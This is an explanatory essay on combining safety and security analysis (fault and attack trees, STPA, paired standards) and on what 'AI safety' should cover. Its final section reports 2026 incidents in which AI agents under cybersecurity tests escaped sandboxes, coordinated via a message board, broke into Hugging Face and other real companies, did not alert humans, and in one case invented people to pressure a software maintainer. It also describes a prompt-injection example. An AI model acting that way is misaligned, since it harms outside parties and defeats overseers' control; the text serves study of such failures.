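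Adding the ratings can mislead. Suppose each runs from 1 to 3, and two ports on a vehicle give access to equally dangerous functions. For a port sealed inside the bodywork, the analyst enters 3 for motivation, 3 for capabilities, 1 for reachability and 1 for the familiarity of the design, which add up to 8. For a port that connects to the internet, the analyst enters 2 for everything, which also adds up to 8. But an attacker needs both a motive and access, so high motivation does not make up for a port that almost nobody can reach. Multiplying the ratings would give 9 for the sealed port and 16 for the other. Neither number is a probability, and analysts seldom have records of attacks that would show whether a failure and an attack with the same score are equally likely.

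SAHARA, a method from the car industry, keeps the two analyses apart for longer. Safety engineers first classify hazards under their own standard, ISO 26262. Analysts then list possible attacks with STRIDE, a security checklist, and rate each attack by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical its effects would be. They pass an attack on to the safety analysis only if its criticality is above 2 and it could violate a safety goal. The security team therefore handles the theft of a driver's address book alone, but shares a false braking command with the safety team.

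This is more of a handover than a merger. The safety engineers don't have to read about stolen address books, but they will never hear about a dangerous attack if someone mistakenly gives it a criticality of 2.

### A tree with faults and attacks

Fault trees allow a closer combination. In the 1990s, security engineers had adapted them into attack trees, which work backwards from an attacker's goal to the steps that could achieve it. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 14 joint modelling methods and found that half combine fault trees with attack trees. In the simplest of these combinations, the analyst takes an event in the fault tree, such as a valve that fails to open, and adds below it the ways someone could cause it on purpose.

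Consider again a plant where the pressure rises dangerously 0.1 times a year and the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands. An accidental explosion requires both events. The tree therefore joins them with an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies:

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 explosions a year, or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that an attacker who gets into the plant's network could both raise the pressure and disable the protection, and that the chance of a successful attack is 0.01 a year. The attack is a second route to the explosion, so the tree joins the two routes with an OR gate, and the analyst adds:

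0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 explosions a year, or about one in 99 years.

(Strictly, the analyst should subtract the chance that both happen in the same year, but it is tiny.)

The first figure was correct for accidents. It was so low because it was calculated as if the rise in pressure and the failure of the protection were independent, and they aren't if one person can cause both. The attack also changes which improvements are worth paying for. A protection system that fails ten times less often would cut the total by less than 1 percent, from 0.0101 to 0.01001, while halving the attacker's chance of success would cut it almost by half.

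An analyst who includes the attacker can still underestimate the risk. Suppose the analyst adds 0.01 to each side of the AND gate, as if one attacker might raise the pressure and an unrelated one might disable the protection. The result is 0.11 × 0.011 = 0.00121, or one explosion in about 830 years, which is about an eighth of the correct rate. The tree has to show that the same attack causes both events.

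A similar mistake can occur when an attack does harm only in combination with accidental failures, because attackers can sometimes wait for those failures. Kolb and colleagues report an argument that such an attack is very unlikely to succeed if the failures are independent and improbable. But if an intruder disables the protection and nobody notices for a year, the chance that the pressure rises by accident during that year is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10 percent.

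Fault trees and attack trees also combine probabilities differently. Suppose an attacker could enter the plant's network with a stolen password, which has a 0.01 chance of success, or through an infected maintenance laptop, which has a 0.004 chance. The fault-tree rule gives the chance that at least one works, which is 1 − 0.99 × 0.996, or about 0.014. The usual attack-tree rule gives 0.01, because the attacker will choose the better route. Anyone who combines the trees has to decide whether to expect an attacker with only one try, which suits the attack-tree rule, or one who can try both routes, which suits the fault-tree rule.

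### Where the attack probability comes from

The obvious objection to this calculation is that nobody knows whether the 0.01 is right. The owners can test valves thousands of times, but they cannot run the plant for a thousand years and count the attacks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) raises a similar objection to security scoring schemes, citing criticism that they lack academic rigour and produce subjective scores.

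Some methods avoid the problem by keeping the units separate. In one extended fault tree that Chockalingam and colleagues describe, a combination of accidental events receives a probability, a combination of attacks receives a rating, and a mixed combination receives both. The accidental explosion would have a probability of 0.0001 a year, and the attack might have a rating of "medium". This doesn't help the owners decide whether to spend their money on a better valve or a better password system.

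Another option is to estimate what an attack would cost instead of how likely it is to happen. Kolb and colleagues describe attack-fault trees in which analysts give the attacker a profile, including skills and resources, and calculate how likely an attack is to succeed within a given budget. The system's owners still have to judge who would spend that much.

For many decisions, though, a rough judgement is enough. Suppose the owners are willing to accept one explosion in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. Accidents account for 0.0001 of that, so the chance of a successful attack has to stay below 0.0009 a year. The owners don't need to know whether the true chance is 0.01 or 0.03, because both are much too high. After the Triton attack, it would be hard to argue that a plant whose safety system accepts changes over a network is below the limit.

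Even an accurate attack probability could not be treated like a failure rate, because attacks can come in clusters. If 100 plants each had a 0.01 chance a year of an accidental explosion, there would be about one explosion a year, and they would mostly come separately. If the danger instead came from attackers who had found a flaw in a protection system that all the plants used, there might be no explosions for decades and then a dozen in one month. The long-run average could be the same, but the fire service would need very different plans.

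### How safety and security affect each other

Engineers also need to know how fixing a safety problem affects security, and vice versa. According to Kolb and colleagues, a survey by Kriaa and colleagues lists four relationships between safety and security: independence, mutual reinforcement, conditional dependence and conflict.

An explosion-proof motor casing is a case of independence, because it has no effect on who can read the plant's data. Fire prevention in a data centre is a case of reinforcement, because it protects both the building and the data inside. Conditional dependence means that one property requires the other. For example, a protection system can keep workers safe only if intruders cannot reprogram it. Conflict occurs when a measure that improves one property harms the other, as when a password that keeps strangers out of medical records also delays a doctor in an emergency.

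Most methods that combine safety and security offer little help when the two conflict. Sun and colleagues reviewed 19 methods and classed six as addressing such conflicts, but only two of those include ways to deal with them. Kolb and colleagues found that only five of the 14 methods they examined could represent all four relationships between safety and security. Their standard test was a locked door, which keeps out a burglar but traps people inside during a fire.

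A reinforced cockpit door contributed to the loss of Germanwings flight 9525. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have cockpit doors that could resist an intruder. Designers also had to consider that the pilots might fall unconscious behind the door. On the flight's Airbus A320, cabin crew could enter an emergency code on a keypad, and the door would unlock after a short delay if nobody in the cockpit responded. Because hijackers might force a flight attendant to give them the code, a switch in the cockpit let a pilot refuse entry and disable the keypad for several minutes.

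On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain tried to break down the door but could not get in. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The switch worked as its designers intended. Someone has to have final control of the lock. If it is the person outside, a hijacker with the code can get in, and if it is the person inside, a pilot who wants to crash the aircraft can keep everyone else out. Writers on joint analysis could fairly call this a conflict, because a security device defeated the emergency access that existed for safety. But Lubitz acted deliberately, so in the narrow sense of safety his crash was a security failure. The lock protected the aircraft against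 attackers in the cabin but exposed it to an attacker in the cockpit. The locked door in a fire is a clearer conflict between safety and security, because nobody intends the fire.

STPA could have exposed the problem without settling which kind of conflict it was. An analyst would list "the pilot refuses entry when the other pilot needs to take control" as an unsafe command, then look for causes, including malice. The designers would still have had to decide whether the person inside or outside the cockpit should have final control of the door.

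Three days after the crash, European regulators recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, but they did not change the lock. In 2016 they relaxed this recommendation and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. A second person might stop a suicidal pilot, but the rule also means that crew members open the door more often and more people spend time alone with a pilot at the controls.

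### Standards in pairs

The organisations that write engineering standards have mostly kept safety and security in separate documents and added points of contact.

| Industry | Safety standard | Security standard | Point of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | IEC 61508 (revised 2010) | IEC 62443 (a series) | If deliberate interference is reasonably foreseeable, the safety standard recommends a security analysis and refers engineers to the security series |
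| Cars | ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Manufacturers must maintain communication between the teams, and the security standard takes its ratings of physical harm from the safety standard |
| Aircraft | ARP4754A (2010) | DO-326A (2014) | Engineers assess how electronic attacks could make the aircraft unsafe, alongside the ordinary safety process |

DO-326A deals with unauthorised electronic interference, so it would not have covered Lubitz, who used the controls he was authorised to use.

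Separate standards have a practical advantage, because safety engineers and security engineers rely on different evidence. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists failure rates and hazard coverage as typical evidence for safety, and blocked attack paths and vulnerability handling for security. It concludes that engineers can analyse safety and security jointly without merging the concepts.

The points of contact matter most when a product changes after its release. If someone finds a way to tamper with a car's brakes, security engineers will want to release a software fix within days, before attackers can use the discovery. Safety engineers may want several weeks to check that the car still stops properly with the new software. A manufacturer that follows both standards has staff who can argue for each position, but it still needs a manager with the authority to decide between them.

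### The record in industry

Researchers have mostly demonstrated the joint methods on small examples, so it is hard to say how well they work. Kolb and colleagues found no large case studies of safety and security together, although there are many of each alone. The examples they list include a chemical plant with eight gates in its tree, an embedded system with five blocks, and a door lock. The main exceptions to this small scale were medium-sized studies of a pipeline and an electrical grid. They also found that researchers had mostly joined existing methods without adding new ways to represent or measure how safety and security affect each other.

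All seven methods that Chockalingam and colleagues examined help to identify risks, and five help to estimate them, but only one covers the decision about which risks to accept. Sun and colleagues found that most of the 19 methods they examined depend on experts' subjective judgement. Methods that use stored knowledge are more consistent, but they need good historical data, and some cannot detect an attack that nobody has recorded.

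STPA has a stronger record when engineers leave security out. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, writes that engineers have tested a newer version of its last step for eight years, with examples from nuclear power, spaceflight and military aircraft. According to the 2018 handbook, most industrial uses had concerned safety, and companies were only starting to apply STPA to security and other properties. The published record may understate what companies do, since a firm has good reason not to publish the weak points it finds in its own plant.

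The way organisations are divided can also stop a good analysis from having any effect. Researchers have found that safety and security at airports come under separate regulations and contracts. Security screeners and safety staff could therefore produce a perfect analysis together and still have no common manager to approve a change to a door.

The evidence so far suggests that joint analysis can find problems that separate teams miss, as Torkildson and colleagues found on the ship they studied. It does not show that organisations using joint analysis suffer fewer accidents or successful attacks.

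### Joint analysis of AI systems

Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI models, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which uses it to study how people could lose control of an AI system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) had already adapted STPA's terms to software that includes machine learning. For example, a hazard might be that the software produces faulty information.

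STPA is appealing for AI because the analyst does not need to find a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard. Leveson made the same argument about the Mars Polar Lander.

The constraints for AI are harder to enforce than those for an aircraft. One constraint in the 2026 study of loss of control requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. A similar rule for aircraft requires braking within a set time of touchdown, which engineers can measure in seconds, but nobody has a common unit for a model's capabilities and the strength of its oversight. The analysis is useful because it identifies what developers need to measure, but they still have to find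 a way to measure it.

Researchers have also combined STPA with tools from security. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to identify the hazards of agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and information-flow control, a technique that restricts where data can go, to enforce the constraints. When such an agent uses a tool, such as a web search, the result often goes into the text the model works from, where it can influence everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent reads a patient's file and then a web page containing a hidden instruction to email the file to a stranger. A rule that medical data may go only to the hospital's own addresses would block that email, as well as one the agent sent to an outside address by mistake. Critics of STPA-Sec had found that it neglected the movement of data, which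 this combination covers.

Researchers still disagree about how attacks should fit into such an analysis. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that safety frameworks can often absorb security analysis, because a threat is a type of hazard. In Leveson's terms, though, a hazard is a state of the system, so a person who hides an instruction on a web page is not one. The hazard is that an agent that has read the page can send out medical data.

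Engineers are also starting to use LLMs to carry out STPA, which is slow and expensive to do by hand. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool, treating the model, the software that checks its work and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis found that the tool might fail to log a call to the model, change its own governing rules between runs, or email a report that still contained errors. It also found that someone could steer the results by tampering with the description of the system under study. Better records would help catch the missing log entry and the changed rules, but they would not be enough to catch the tampering, because they would show a properly conducted analysis of the wrong system.

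## The view that "AI safety" should cover every harm from AI

Engineers who analyse accidents and attacks together can still call them by separate names, safety and security. In AI, many people call the combined subject "AI safety", which in its broadest sense means preventing any harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, catastrophic or minor. People who defend this broad sense mainly want to settle which research belongs to the field and whose advice governments should hear, whereas Leveson widened "safety" because she thought one method of analysis could handle every cause of a loss.

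### How the term widened

AI safety began outside engineering. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Lin and colleagues write that such concerns became prominent from the mid-2000s. The fear was that a powerful system would behave in ways its makers had not intended, and human attackers played little part in it.

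*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject closer to everyday machine learning. The paper is about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from a badly chosen objective, careless training or other mistakes in building a system. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on not seeing any. It might throw away somebody's phone because asking about every object would take too long. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new ways to clean. Habits it learned in the office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

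All of these problems can arise without an adversary. Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk. They supported work on security, privacy and fairness but did not cover those subjects. They also set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation.

The AI researcher David Krueger belongs to the community that worries about human extinction. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls that "AI safety" caught on around 2015 as a way to make that worry respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's view of other people's motives. Amodei and colleagues said they chose practical problems because researchers could already run experiments on them, and both explanations could be true.

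Deliberate harm was still a separate subject two years later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts its topic with the AI safety literature, which it describes as being about unintended harms. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, treats attacks as part of safety ("ML" is machine learning). Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The 2021 research agenda includes making models withstand adversaries, detecting malicious users, and using machine learning to defend computers against cyberattacks. It also includes finding backdoors, as when someone has secretly trained a facial recognition system to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

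The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe AI system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The 2025 edition mentioned deliberate misuse only in its examples, not in the definition itself. But the new edition covers fewer kinds of harm. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition discussed, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It is meant to complement broader assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. That panel's subjects include human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

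The leading AI companies draw a similar line. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorts research papers by topic, adopts what it calls the dominant definition in these companies' safety frameworks. That definition covers misuse, loss of control and help with making weapons, but the study counts most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. A definition can therefore be broad by including every cause of harm or by including every kind of harm. Much current usage is broad only about causes.

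### The Safety Conception

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition of AI safety based on the field's aim. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm, its cause and the researcher's methods make no difference. Work on biased hiring software and work on stopping terrorists from using AI to make a virus both count.

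Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would agree with this view if asked, but that in practice they treat bias and privacy as marginal. Their evidence for the agreement is weaker than they suggest, because two of the definitions they quote, one of them from Amodei and colleagues, refer to *unintended* behaviour and so leave out deliberate attacks. This hardly affects their main argument, which is about what "AI safety" ought to mean.

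They judge a definition by whether it explains why typical AI safety projects belong to one field and whether using it would help reduce harm. They compare their own definition with two rivals. One, the Catastrophic Conception, is that AI safety is about catastrophes that future systems might cause. The other, the Engineering Conception, is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so research counts only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

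Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a lot of technical work on AI fits the Engineering Conception, but they reject the requirement that work use engineering methods to count as AI safety. That requirement would exclude Bostrom's argument that intelligent systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources, as well as attempts to estimate how likely such systems are to cause a disaster. It would also exclude philosophical work on what it means to align AI with human values, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

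Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about the philosophy, because a fault tree can't show whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. The licensing proposals are a worse example, because system safety has always included management and organisations, and an engineer using STPA could treat a regulator as one more controller. They also write that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for the harms of autonomous AI agents, but researchers have since used STPA to study how people could lose control of an AI system. Their objection also doesn't apply to everyone who wants more safety engineering in AI. Dobbe, who says the 2025 International AI Safety Report mistakes reliability for safety, could accept the Safety Conception and still argue that AI researchers should use engineers' methods much more.

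Critics of the Catastrophic Conception point out that small and large harms can have the same source. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from texts containing both. The critics also imagine two papers that report similar experiments on an existing model, only one of which links its results to future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper counts as AI safety, although both contribute equally to knowledge. The critics also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the harms they cause now.

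Their argument about reducing harm is less convincing. They imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects solely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The first does best, but this follows almost automatically from how it is described. Adopting a broad definition does not enable a funder to compare an audit of hiring software with a study of deceptive AI. A funder who can't make that comparison might do better to set aside some money for each.

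People who fear extinction may also worry that their work would lose priority in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, but they suspect it would not. So the disagreement about the definition is partly about how likely and how preventable catastrophes are, which no definition can settle.

Even the Safety Conception leaves a lot out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on whether those who use AI hold power legitimately, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on new benefits such as better forms of political representation. The conception also doesn't cover all of reliability or security. A translation program that is out of order two days a week may be a nuisance without harming anyone. Stealing a model's weights also falls outside the conception if the thief never uses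 them, because the AI system has caused no harm.

### One word for the public

There is also a practical case for the broad use. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. The model may have made an error, an attacker may have tampered with its training data, or a display fault may have dropped a decimal point. The harm to the patient is the same in all three cases, and the patient should not have to work out which discipline failed before making a complaint. A single "AI safety" office could take the complaint, but it would still have to find the cause, because retraining the model will not keep out an attacker or repair a display.

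A broad term can also bring together people who would not otherwise cooperate. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and fewer would probably have joined an effort devoted only to superintelligence. Lin and colleagues want researchers to use narrower terms but accept that the broad one can be useful in public debate and high-level policy.

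Krueger describes how this harmed the people who had wanted the coalition. When he became a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger's community had popularised "existential safety" because "AI safety" no longer referred specifically to the danger of extinction. He also writes that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry associated "AI safety" with "wokeness", and used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some organisations then switched to the term "AI security". If his account is right, sharing a name exposed each group to the other groups' opponents.

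### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, study how the meaning of "AI safety" has widened, without recommending a definition. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to cover more over time. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" to mean children repeatedly and deliberately picking on weaker children. The word later spread to milder behaviour, such as acts that were neither repeated nor intended, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

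Fearnley and Habli measure how far the meaning of "safety" has moved from its definition in safety science, where a system is safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mostly means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. They choose this definition because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, the definition underlies standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and it is clear enough to compare with later uses.

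The horizontal creep they describe adds two kinds of harm. The first is systemic injustice, which includes biased decisions about jobs and loans and the erosion of democracy through convincing fake news. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked for a definition of AI safety covering accidents, misuse, damage to society, and poor working conditions among people who help build AI. The second is existential risk, such as a superintelligent system taking control of weapons or infrastructure. The vertical creep mainly lowers the threshold for what counts as harm to health. Researchers now propose safety tests for whether a chatbot makes its users anxious or emotionally dependent, and some count offensive language as a safety problem.

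Fearnley and Habli's account of creep describes current usage persuasively, but it is doubtful as history. In AI, concern about existential risk was there from the start, and more ordinary engineering, such as making self-driving cars safe, came later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, so some of what they call creep is the difference between two traditions that began separately. They would also have found much less change in the meaning of "safety" if they had started from Leveson's much wider definition.

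They also say little about the inclusion of attackers in 2021, the change that matters most to engineers choosing between safety and security methods. A definition that lists health, property and the environment specifies what to protect, but not whether the damage has to be accidental, so this change does not fit neatly on either of their axes.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress, but they see an advantage for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Most safety cases so far have dealt with physical harm. If "safe" might also mean safe from discrimination or emotional distress, developers have to say which harms they considered and for whom they reduced the risk.

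John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to deal with discrimination and redundancies too. Both complaints are about overload, because an inspector who has to check wiring, pay and recruitment may check none of them well.

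Fearnley and Habli are neutral about the trend, but they warn that the word "safety" could become useless in practice if everything is a safety issue. They also cite research on "safetywashing", in which developers present a general improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini feared that companies would exploit a narrow definition, so neither a narrow nor a broad definition will protect the public from a company that wants to mislead people.

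### Safety and alignment

"Alignment" has become a rival name for much of the same work. It usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A researcher recently described his own work to Krueger as "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

In the sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that researchers invented "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system that people could trust not to act against them. The meaning changed with GPT-3, a language model that came before ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if a user typed a list of other fruits with their translations, then added "apple" and left its translation blank, but it did not follow plain instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to turn models like it into products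 that followed instructions. Many researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what they want. Krueger objects that a model can fail at this because it lacks the ability, not because of its goals.

He separates alignment from assurance, which is knowing whether a system is aligned. A company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model has seemed well behaved so far. He also separates doing what the user intends from sharing the user's values. A translation program only needs to do what its user intends, but shared values matter for an agent that decides its own next steps.

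Alignment is still not the same as safety. A chatbot that writes convincing letters for a fraudster does exactly what its user intends, but it also helps commit fraud. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* treats alignment as one requirement among others, and argues that developers who equate safety with meeting a system's intended purpose have given up responsibility for safety. Krueger notes that the confusions he lists all make the situation seem better than it is.

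### Official vocabularies

Officials have often kept the terms apart. NIST, the US standards agency, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Three of them are "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient", and the rest concern accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

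| Document | Reliability | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability from unauthorised access and use |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Consistent performance, with "robustness" against errors and faults | No separate requirement in this article, though protecting health and safety is an aim of the whole Act | "Cybersecurity" against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities |
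| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Consistently performing the intended function under the conditions the system was designed for | Being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction | Resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code |

NIST also has an umbrella term, "trustworthy", which leaves "safe" free to mean something close to what it means in safety science and lets NIST discuss trade-offs between characteristics. The International AI Safety Report uses "safety" both as the name of the whole subject and as one entry in its glossary, next to security and reliability. This shows that people can use the broad label and still define each term separately.

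Even with separate terms, people can misunderstand each other. Suppose someone puts stickers on a road sign so that a car's software misreads it. Under Article 15 this is a cybersecurity problem, because "robustness" there refers to errors and faults. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a robustness problem and place it inside safety. "Systemic risk" also has two meanings. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it means risk from the way AI changes society, such as the loss of jobs, while in the EU Act it means risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A company that has to follow both documents needs to check how each one defines the terms they share.

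### A shared name and a shared analysis

The claim that "AI safety" is a legitimate name for the prevention of every harm from AI is easily confused with the claim that researchers may analyse those harms as if they were a single problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case for the name, since the projects they group together share an aim. Fearnley and Habli show that the name can cause confusion, but explicit definitions would remove much of it.

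The claim about analysis needs separate evidence, and there is a little. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a model trained to withstand worst-case attacks may also handle rare accidents better, so researchers might one day unify the two kinds of robustness. For now, they discuss accidents and attacks separately.

Hate speech and bomb instructions can both come from text in a model's training data, but removing that text may reduce one harm far more than the other. Suppose developers remove much of it, and each kind of output falls from one request in 10,000 to one in 100,000. If people make ten million ordinary requests a day, cases of hate speech fall from about 1,000 a day to about 100, a clear improvement. Someone who wants to build a bomb needs about 100,000 attempts instead of 10,000, but one success is enough, and a computer can make the attempts. A cleverly worded request might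 also work much sooner.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. Merging would help in this case because the people worried about hate speech and those worried about bombs would be cleaning the same data. The merged team would still need one person to measure how often ordinary users encounter hate speech, and another to spend weeks trying to extract bomb-making instructions from the model.

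## Do merged terms hide hazards? The agent break-ins of 2026

People who use one name for accidents, attacks and misbehaving models may prepare for one of these and overlook the others. We can check this worry against events in the summer of 2026, when AI agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute targeted real computer systems unrelated to the tests. All three organisations ran the tests to find out how dangerous the models could be. People soon disagreed about whether safety, security or alignment had failed.

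### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that OpenAI meant to have no access to the internet or to the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck, mostly on these tasks, left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

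OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right flags but had read that a second check would reject flags obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

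In their reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside their task. One agent wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model was attacking a fictional network built by an outside company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. Another broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

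The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

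### The quarrel over what had failed

On 21 July OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Three days later its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it marked "an important moment for AI safety". Other people mostly used only one of these descriptions.

Many security practitioners saw the break-ins as a failure to take ordinary precautions. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos described the OpenAI case as more of a containment story than an attacker story. When Anthropic published its own cases, McKerchar drew the same lesson from them in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, wrote that "Neither system developed malicious intent". In Sancho's account, the models pursued the objectives they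 were given, and the environments around them proved less reliable than expected. Sancho recommended limiting what an agent can reach and what it is permitted to do, as security staff already do with people and ordinary software.

Not all security professionals agreed. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, complained that everyone in cybersecurity was losing their minds and urged perspective. iximiuz Labs, in *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, was not greatly surprised that attackers can combine several weaknesses, but found it far more surprising that agents were already so good at it.

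Many AI safety researchers thought the agents' conduct was the main problem. On this view, better containment only postpones the problem, because more capable agents will find more ways around it and may learn to hide their reasoning. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, called the break-in the kind of "warning shot" safety advocates had long worried about, and OpenAI later used the same phrase. Anthropic accepted that isolating its tests from the internet would have prevented its own incidents, but added that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

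In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a middle position. They are computer scientists who think society can manage AI by identifying specific risks and dealing with each one. They called the incidents "primarily a security story" and agreed that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, but they rejected the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old methods. They consider AI control, which means keeping a capable agent within limits even if it misbehaves, an unsolved problem that needs research, usable tools and organisations that adopt them. They expect extra money to do more good in AI control than in alignment.

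They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model.

Their word "primarily" is hard to defend as a claim about causes, because Anthropic's break-ins needed both an open connection and a model that attacked through it, and removing either would have prevented them. It is easier to defend as advice, because engineers know how to cut a test machine off from the internet, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will stop when it should. But the advice can't be followed when an agent needs the internet to do its job. A company that asks an agent to book travel or install software has to rely instead on narrower permissions, monitoring and the agent's own conduct.

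Kapoor and Narayanan also write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since tested its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning and found that it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging support for their claim, although OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran the test.

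### One incident in four parts

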